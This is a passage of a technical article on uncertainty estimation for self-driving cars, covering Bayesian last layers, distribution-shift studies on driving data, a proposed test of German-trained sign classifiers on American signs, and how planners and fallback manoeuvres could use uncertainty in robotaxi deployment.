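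### Bayesian last layers on driver videos

Vellenga and colleagues tested Bayesian last layers on driving data, although not on signs. Their networks classify short videos by what the driver is doing or about to do, such as turning left or changing lanes. They used 2,898 clips from China, 594 from the United States and 341 from England. To make some videos unfamiliar, they removed the rarest or the most common manoeuvre from the training data and checked whether the network was more uncertain about it. For the small English set, they removed three rare manoeuvres together and did not run the test with the most common one.

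The comparison covered a standard softmax network, an ensemble of five networks and six last-layer methods. The six were last-layer Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the variational layer of Harrison and colleagues, an older variational layer that gives each weight its own Gaussian, DDU, and two ways of putting several ordinary classifiers on one extractor.

| Method (AUROC) | China, rarest | China, most common | US, rarest | US, most common | England, rare |
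|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, best setting for each seed | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one setting for all seeds | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Variational layer, best setting for each seed | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
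| Variational layer, one setting for all seeds | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

(The seed is the number that determines a run's random choices. The variational layer is that of Harrison and colleagues.)

In these rows, which use the best settings for each seed, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo looks far better than the standard network. But the search covered up to 1,980 combinations of prior width, number of samples and other settings for each of five seeds, so some of the best combinations will have done well by luck. When Vellenga and colleagues used one combination for all five seeds, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's average AUROC over the five tests fell from 0.90 to 0.55, barely above the standard network's 0.54. The variational layer's average fell from 0.72 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

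Even the rows with one setting are optimistic, because that setting had the best average detection score. A developer with only German signs would have to choose a setting without that score. The rows with the best settings give the last-layer methods an unfair advantage over the standard network and the ensemble, which had no comparable search.

On familiar manoeuvres, the choice of setting mattered less in the larger datasets. With one setting for all seeds, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo layer correctly recognised 88.4% of the Chinese clips, compared with 87.2% for the standard network. A developer who checked only this good accuracy would not have known that detection of unfamiliar clips was so unstable.

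The AUROC of 0.19 in the English test means that, given one familiar and one unfamiliar clip, the standard network was more confident about the unfamiliar one about four times out of five. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 32 unfamiliar clips. But a value this far below 0.5 illustrates how a classifier can treat unfamiliar inputs as unusually clear examples of a familiar class. For example, it might classify a yellow diamond as a perfect "priority road" sign.

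### A racing track and two new cities

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) worked with a small driverless racing car that follows a track marked by traffic cones. Their classifier uses a camera image to classify the track ahead as straight or bending left or right, with three degrees of sharpness in each direction. They had 919 ordinary images, 184 of them for testing. They used another 268 images, with fallen cones, randomly placed cones or confusing turns, only to test uncertainty.

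The paper compares a standard network, a Bayesian network and a random-set network, which can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "medium or sharp left", without dividing it among them. The Bayesian network used the Laplace bridge, a formula that turns a Gaussian over the logits into a distribution over class probabilities without random draws. The paper does not specify whether only the last layer of this network was Bayesian.

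The random-set network was right on 75.5% of the ordinary test images, the standard network on 67.9% and the Bayesian network on 56.5%. With all left turns merged into one class and all right turns into another, the Bayesian network did slightly better than the standard one, at 82.6% against 81.1%.

The poor result with seven classes is weak evidence against Bayesian last layers. A Laplace approximation added to a trained classifier rarely changes the predicted label, so it should not lower accuracy by 11 points. Either the Bayesian network started from different trained weights or something went wrong in the approximation. The test set is also small, so 11 points is only about 21 images.

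To assess uncertainty, Manchingal and colleagues compared the networks' entropies on ordinary and ambiguous images. The standard network's entropies were mostly low. The Bayesian network's clustered around 1.3 even on many ordinary images, while the random-set network's rose clearly on the ambiguous ones. They used the random-set network's entropy to control the car's speed. Two of the researchers had helped develop random-set networks, and the team reports no AUROC for the comparison, so an independent test on more images would be useful.

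Moving a car to a new city is a shift more like crossing a border. To study such shifts, Malinin, Band and colleagues assembled 600,000 traffic scenes from six places in *Shifts* (2021). A model is given five seconds of traffic and predicts where a vehicle will go over the next five. The training scenes came from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted test scenes came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain or snow. The researchers tested two kinds of prediction network, alone and in ensembles of up to five, but did not test a Bayesian last layer.

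For an ensemble of five networks, of the kind that detected errors better, the distance between the true path and the closest predicted path was about 30% larger in the new cities than in Moscow. But the ensemble's uncertainty hardly distinguished the two groups of scenes, with an AUROC of 0.521, compared with 0.528 for a single network. Malinin and colleagues suggest that traffic may be so unpredictable everywhere that this aleatoric uncertainty hides the epistemic uncertainty caused by the new location.

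They also argue that high uncertainty where the model makes errors is a better goal than telling old places from new ones. A model may predict a scene in Tel Aviv well, in which case it should be confident, and it may fail on an odd scene in Moscow. On a measure that combines the size of the errors with how well uncertainty identifies them, the five-network ensemble scored 10.6 and a single network scored 12.9 (lower is better). Part of that gain comes from better predictions, so not all of it reflects better uncertainty.

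In the same collection's weather task, ensembles predict the type of precipitation. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar climates and seasons with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for total entropy. But total entropy was slightly better at identifying which predictions to trust. A developer may therefore need one score to recognise a foreign sign and another to decide whether to trust the predicted label.

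### The missing test on foreign signs

None of these studies trained a Bayesian last layer on one country's signs and measured its uncertainty on another's. A short literature search found no such test either, although one may exist.

The closest experiment is in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023). Its small network has a distribution over the weights of every layer and was trained on just two classes of German signs, "construction ahead" and "50 km/h speed limit". For nine out of ten international signs, the researchers could prove that the network stays uncertain under any sufficiently small change to the image. With ordinary training, the network was 98% accurate on German test images, but the researchers could not guarantee its uncertainty on any image, so these guarantees seem to depend on special training for robustness.

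That is encouraging, but ten signs are very few. If they were a random sample, nine out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A network with two classes also has far fewer chances to mistake a foreign sign for a familiar one than a network with 43. And because every layer was Bayesian, the result is little evidence of how a distribution over the last layer alone would perform.

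A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would train a feature extractor on the 43 German classes and try it with a standard last layer (with and without temperature scaling), a last-layer Laplace approximation and a variational last layer. They would compare these with a deep ensemble and a density method such as DDU. The test signs could come from ARTS, TS-1M's American collection of 36,187 images in 175 classes.

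The American signs would have to be divided into groups, because the right response is not the same for all of them.

| American signs | Example | Desired response from a German-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same design and meaning | Stop sign | The right label, with high confidence |
| Same meaning, different design | Yellow diamond with a deer | The right label, or low confidence |
| No matching German class | Yellow diamond with a black cross | Low confidence |

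A single AUROC for German against American signs would penalise a classifier for being confident about an American stop sign, which it classifies correctly. A better test would measure how well uncertainty separates misclassified signs from correctly classified ones, with a separate result for yellow diamonds labelled "priority road". The researchers should also set a threshold that flags, say, 5% of correctly classified German signs, and count the misclassified American signs whose uncertainty falls below it, for both total and epistemic uncertainty.

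The stop signs would also serve as a control. American photographs come from different cameras and roads, so a network might become uncertain about them for reasons unrelated to the signs. If its uncertainty rose as much for stop signs as for yellow diamonds, the photographs would be the main cause. Training on American signs and testing on German ones would provide another check.

The driver-video results show why the researchers must choose the prior and all other settings before they look at any American sign. They could make these choices using held-out German signs, random noise or signs from a third country, as long as they use the same data for every method. They should then repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds and report all the runs.

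Earlier tests on similar photographs suggest that the gain in AUROC may be only about 0.01, so the test needs many signs. With 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images, an AUROC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.007. Scoring all methods on the same images would make small differences easier to detect. But several photographs of the same physical sign provide little more information than one, so the number of different signs matters more than the number of images.

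The researchers could also record the features that the extractor produces for every yellow diamond. If a misread diamond has nearly the same features as a German priority sign, the problem is in the extractor, and no last layer could have flagged the sign. If the features differ but confidence stays high, the problem is in the last layer or its prior. The researchers could measure the benefit of better features by repeating the test with an extractor trained on signs from many countries, excluding the United States, and a last layer trained only on German signs.

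The computation would take little time. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, ResNet-50 took about five minutes for one pass through the million training images on four data-centre processors. The German benchmark is about a twentieth of that size, so 40 passes would take roughly 11 minutes. Most of the work would be matching the 175 American classes to the 43 German ones and deciding, for each sign, which response counts as correct.

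## What the car can do with the uncertainty

To turn a probability into an action, a developer has to decide how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that driving on as if on a priority road, when the sign means something else, costs 100 on average. That figure combines a few crashes with many times when nothing happens. Slowing down needlessly costs 5, for the delay and the small risk to traffic behind. The units are arbitrary, and correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of "priority road", the expected costs are

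driving on: 100 × (1 − p)

slowing down: 5 × p

The standard network assigns 98.2% confidence to both the German priority sign and the American warning sign. At that confidence, the expected loss is 1.8 for driving on and 4.9 for slowing down, so the car drives on past both. The Bayesian last layer has an uncertain pictogram weight, which lowers the confidence for the American sign to 73.6%. The expected loss for that sign is then 26.4 for driving on and 3.7 for slowing down, so the car slows down. The confidence for the German sign is 97.9%, so the car still drives on past it.

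The two costs are equal at p = 100/105, or 95.2%, so the threshold depends on the developer's cost estimates. It would be 90%, as in the earlier examples, if wrongly driving on cost 45, and 99.5% if it cost 1,000. At 99.5%, the car would slow down even for ordinary German priority signs.

The calculation treats 73.6% as a real probability, which it is not, and uses the same penalty for ignoring any other meaning the sign might have. Ignoring a deer warning is usually less serious than ignoring a sign that announces a stop, but the German classifier has no class for signs that announce a stop, so the developer has to pick an average penalty for meanings the classifier doesn't know.

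### False alarms

Unfamiliar signs are rare on a car's home roads. Suppose that one sign in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 95% of these and 5% of the familiar ones. In 100,000 signs, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar signs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar signs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real, even though the detector is very good. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar signs followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be 0.99, compared with roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for most methods in the tests on similar photographs.

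A car that slowed down at every alarm would do worse than one with no detector. Its 4,995 needless slowdowns would add about 25,000 units of loss, while the 95 real alarms would prevent at most 9,500. After a single alarm, the chance that the sign is unfamiliar is 1.9%, so the expected loss is at most 1.9 units from driving on and 4.9 from slowing down. Slowing down at an alarm becomes the better choice when about one sign in 380 is unfamiliar.

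The Bayesian layer's 73.6% depends only on the sign's features and the weights, so it doesn't account for how rare American warning signs are on German roads. On those roads, a yellow diamond with something black inside is far more likely to be a priority sign with a sticker than an American warning sign, so slowing down for it is usually a mistake.

### Evidence from several frames and several signs

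Several frames of the same sign provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations, because every frame shows the same pictogram and the same uncertain weight multiplies it each time. If the car treated the frames as independent and multiplied the odds, three frames at 73.6% would give 95.6%, enough to make it drive on, and 11 frames would give 99.999%. The warning would disappear even though the car had learned nothing new about pictograms. The car should instead draw one set of last-layer weights, apply it to all the frames, repeat this with other draws, and then average the results.

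Different signs provide more independent evidence. In a country where half of the signs are unfamiliar, the detector would flag half of all signs, compared with about 5% at home. If alarms at home were independent, the detector would flag five or more signs in a set of ten only about once in 14,000 sets. A car that counted its recent alarms could therefore detect a change of country within a few minutes, even though a single alarm is weak evidence.

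When half of the signs are unfamiliar, 95% of the car's alarms are correct, but 5% of the signs that raise no alarm are unfamiliar too. If each of these could lead to a mistake with a loss of 100, the expected loss is 5.0 for driving on and 4.8 for slowing down. A car using this rate should therefore slow down even for signs that raise no alarm, and should probably stop relying on its sign classifier altogether.

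Satellite positioning is a simpler way to detect a border, and it also helps with the British 50 sign, which never causes an alarm. Counting alarms is more useful for changes that don't involve crossing a border, such as a redesign of the national signs. A high count doesn't identify the cause, because fog or a dirty lens could also produce many alarms at once.

### Passing uncertainty to the planner

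In many self-driving cars, the sign classifier is one part of a longer chain. Perception software interprets the sensor data, prediction software estimates what other road users will do, and planning software chooses a path. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), McAllister, Gal and colleagues argued that each part should pass its uncertainty to the next instead of a single best answer.

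In one fatal crash, a car's perception software confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky, and the error carried through to the planning. In a hypothetical example, an oncoming car at a junction is about to turn across the self-driving car's path, but the perception software misses the oncoming car's indicator. If it reports only its best guess, the prediction software assumes that the other car will go straight. If it also reports a reasonable chance that the car is in the turning lane with its indicator on, the planner can allow for a turn and avoid the crash.

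The same reasoning applies to the yellow diamond. Suppose a car is waiting in a side road, and its driver would pull out 1% of the time if the self-driving car had priority and 30% of the time otherwise. Given only the label "priority road", the prediction software would estimate the risk as 1%. Given the label's probability of 73.6%, it would estimate 0.736 × 1% + 0.264 × 30% = 8.7%, which is a good reason to slow down. If the side road were empty, the same doubt about the sign would hardly matter, and the self-driving car could keep its speed. A fixed confidence threshold in the classifier would lead to the same response in both cases.

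McAllister and colleagues note that a planner cannot simply minimise the chance of a collision, because a car that did so would never move. Similarly, if needless slowing had zero cost in the cost example, the car would slow down at every sign. They also want developers to judge each component by its effect on the driving, which a higher AUROC may not improve. For example, lowering the American sign's confidence from 98.2% to 96% would correctly rank it below the German sign, but the car would still drive on past both.

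The argument is supported by reasoning and invented cases, not by a driving experiment. Passing uncertainty to the later stages also takes computation. One method is to draw samples of what the perception software might have seen and run the later stages on each. McAllister and colleagues consider this method of limited use in real time. Drawing samples takes little computation with a Bayesian last layer, but the later stages don't run faster. For road signs, the planner could often use just two cases, "priority road" and "not priority road", weighted by their probabilities.

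### Systems that output a path

Some newer systems have no separate sign classifier. These end-to-end systems use one large network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data directly into a path. According to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, cars with an end-to-end system from Nuro are being tested on public roads around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel.

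Filos, Tigas and colleagues, including McAllister and Gal, later tested a planner of this general kind in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). They trained an ensemble of networks on recordings of expert driving. Each network estimates how likely an expert would be to follow a given path in the current scene. The planner searches for a path that leads towards the destination and scores well across the ensemble. One version averages the networks' scores, and a more cautious version uses the lowest.

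Suppose three networks give these log-likelihoods to two possible paths at an unfamiliar junction:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | −1 | −1 | −9 | −3.7 | −9 |
| Slow down | −3 | −3 | −2 | −2.7 | −3 |

A planner using only network 1 or network 2 would drive on, but slowing down has both the higher average score and the higher lowest score. The variance of the scores, which measures how much the networks disagree, is 14.2 for driving on and 0.2 for slowing down. The planner can therefore find a path that scores acceptably under every network, even when the networks disagree about the scene.

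Filos and colleagues trained the planners in one simulated town and tested them on kinds of road that the town didn't have. A trial counted as a success if the car reached its destination without a crash or a traffic violation.

| Planner | Unusual turns (70 trials) | Hills (40 trials) | Roundabouts (50 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
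| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The version that used the highest score also had several networks but did no better overall than a single network, so the improvement seems to come from how the planner handles disagreement among the networks. Even the best version failed at most roundabouts. On the unusual turns, the averaging version had about 40% more violations and crashes per kilometre than the single network, although the margins of error were larger than the difference.

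Filos and colleagues tested the warning signal by collecting 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and examining the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The ensemble's disagreement was a useful warning, but the single network's likelihood was not. A car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres in four seconds, which is enough distance to brake.

They then had an expert, the simulator's autopilot, take over when the disagreement passed a threshold, and the planner learned from the expert's driving. Success rates rose with the number of demonstrations, but this kind of learning can also make a network forget what it learned earlier. The threshold came from the earlier crash tests on unfamiliar roads, and a developer with data from only one country would not have those results.

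Filos and colleagues also tried dropout and write that their method could use any approximation to the posterior, so a developer could replace the separate networks with draws from a Bayesian last layer. This would take much less computation, but every draw would share one feature extractor and miss whatever it fails to detect.

The simplest version would predict a number, such as the speed at which the car should reach the junction, using the regression formula from earlier. Suppose the two features and the covariance match the sign example, and a constant of 10 brings the mean speed to 14 m/s (50 km/h) for both signs. The standard deviation would be 0.45 m/s for the German sign and 6.0 m/s for the American one. A cautious planner could subtract one standard deviation from the mean, which would leave the speed for the German sign almost unchanged and reduce the speed for the American sign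 to 8 m/s (29 km/h).

If the right speed were either 50 km/h or zero, averaging the two would be a mistake, because at 25 km/h the car might move slowly into the path of crossing traffic. A network can avoid this by scoring a fixed set of complete paths. Its last layer is then an ordinary classifier whose classes are paths, so the methods for 43 sign classes would apply directly.

An advantage of a path-based system is that a strange sign causes doubt only where it could change the driving. But if the car drives on past a yellow diamond, an engineer can't tell from the path whether the network misread the sign or never noticed it. McAllister and colleagues recommend that end-to-end systems also produce intermediate outputs that people can inspect. One such output could be a sign label with its own Bayesian last layer.

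### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

A car needs a fallback manoeuvre when it is too uncertain to keep driving normally. Sikar (2024) argues in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* that the system should stop operating or hand over to a human once the data have shifted beyond a tested limit. Handing over works only if someone in the car is ready to drive. A robotaxi without a driver has to slow down, pull over, stop or ask for remote help.

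Manchingal and colleagues made their racing car slow down in steps as the entropy of its prediction rose. It ran at full speed below 2.2 bits, then at 90%, 80% and 60% of the requested speed, and cut the throttle completely at 2.6 bits. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the car slowed for long stretches and often nearly stopped. But it nearly stopped several times on an ordinary lap too. Only 0.4 bits separate full speed from a stop, so a small calibration error can cause a large change in speed. An unnecessary stop does little harm on an empty track, but on a public road it could cause a collision if another car is close behind.

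If the penalty for a needless stop in a traffic lane were 50 instead of 5, and the car could only stop or drive on, the expected penalty for the American sign at 73.6% would be 26.4 for driving on and 36.8 for stopping. The car should then drive on despite the uncertainty.

Needless stops are a problem. Infostart's *Ellepték az önvezető taxik Londont* (2026) describes a London robotaxi that mistook a parked car for the end of a queue and waited behind it until the safety driver steered around it. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard evidence that hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres cause risk (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions Waymo robotaxis that shut down during a power outage in San Francisco. Cars with the same software are likely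 to become uncertain in the same places, so several can stop together and block a road that one stopped car would not.

For the yellow diamond, a better fallback is to assume that crossing traffic might not wait. Gentle braking from 50 to 30 km/h takes about 31 metres. Not counting reaction time, hard braking stops the car in about 6 metres from 30 km/h and 16 metres from 50 km/h. The car can then cross if the junction is clear. On a motorway without junctions, the same doubt would justify a much smaller response.

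Sometimes the car needs no fallback because its normal behaviour is already safe. For example, a car that always waits at a red light complies with a "NO TURN ON RED" sign even if it doesn't recognize the sign.

### Entering a new country

Companies avoid most of these situations by preparing their cars for each new place. In October 2025, Waymo announced that it intended to offer driverless rides in London in 2026 (Waymo, 2025). Its tests there were to begin with safety drivers in an area of 259 square kilometres, according to *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (newmobility.news, 2025).

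People first drove the cars themselves to collect data. Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout* reports that 24 cars spent two months on this, partly to gather data on zebra crossings, which in Britain have flashing yellow beacons instead of traffic lights. By April 2026, Waymo had tested its system on a closed course, driven tens of thousands of miles on London roads and trained the system in a simulated London (Waymo, 2026). It then began autonomous driving with trained specialists at the wheel.

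The driverless service had not opened by late November 2026. Waymo had neither a permit nor guidelines from Transport for London, the city's transport authority, and Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* says the launch is now not expected until 2027. The national government issues the permits but needs the transport authority's consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's roads.

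Uber and the British company Wayve started a robotaxi service in London in September 2026, with 15 cars. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars have private-hire licences, which require a human driver.

A robotaxi that stays inside an approved area and was trained on the local signs should rarely encounter a whole country's unfamiliar signs. If one were using the German classifier in Ohio, these safeguards would have failed. A privately owned car is more likely to encounter unfamiliar signs because its owner can take it across a border at any time.

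But local preparation doesn't remove every surprise. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California, where the company already operated. Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. More cars entered a construction zone in November despite the corrections, and California banned Waymo from its freeways until the company could show it had fixed the problem. An uncertainty estimate could have helped only if it was noticeably higher at a closed ramp than at an open one and the planner had a safe response.

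Uncertainty estimates may be more useful during the preparation itself, when false alarms do much less harm. The detector that would annoy passengers with 4,995 needless slowdowns could help a labelling team find 95 of the 100 unfamiliar signs by checking 5,090 images instead of 100,000.

Manchingal and colleagues tried something similar with their racing-car images, repeatedly adding labels for the images with the most uncertain predictions. With 140 labelled images, their random-set network reached about 75% accuracy, roughly the same as with the full training set. They compared different networks but did not test random selection of images, so the result doesn't show how much labelling they saved by using the uncertainty.

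A company could also track the alarm rate as it adds local signs to the training data. If the rate stayed high in one district, the company could keep safety drivers there longer. A low rate would not prove that the car was ready, since a sign like the British 50 would not trigger an alarm.
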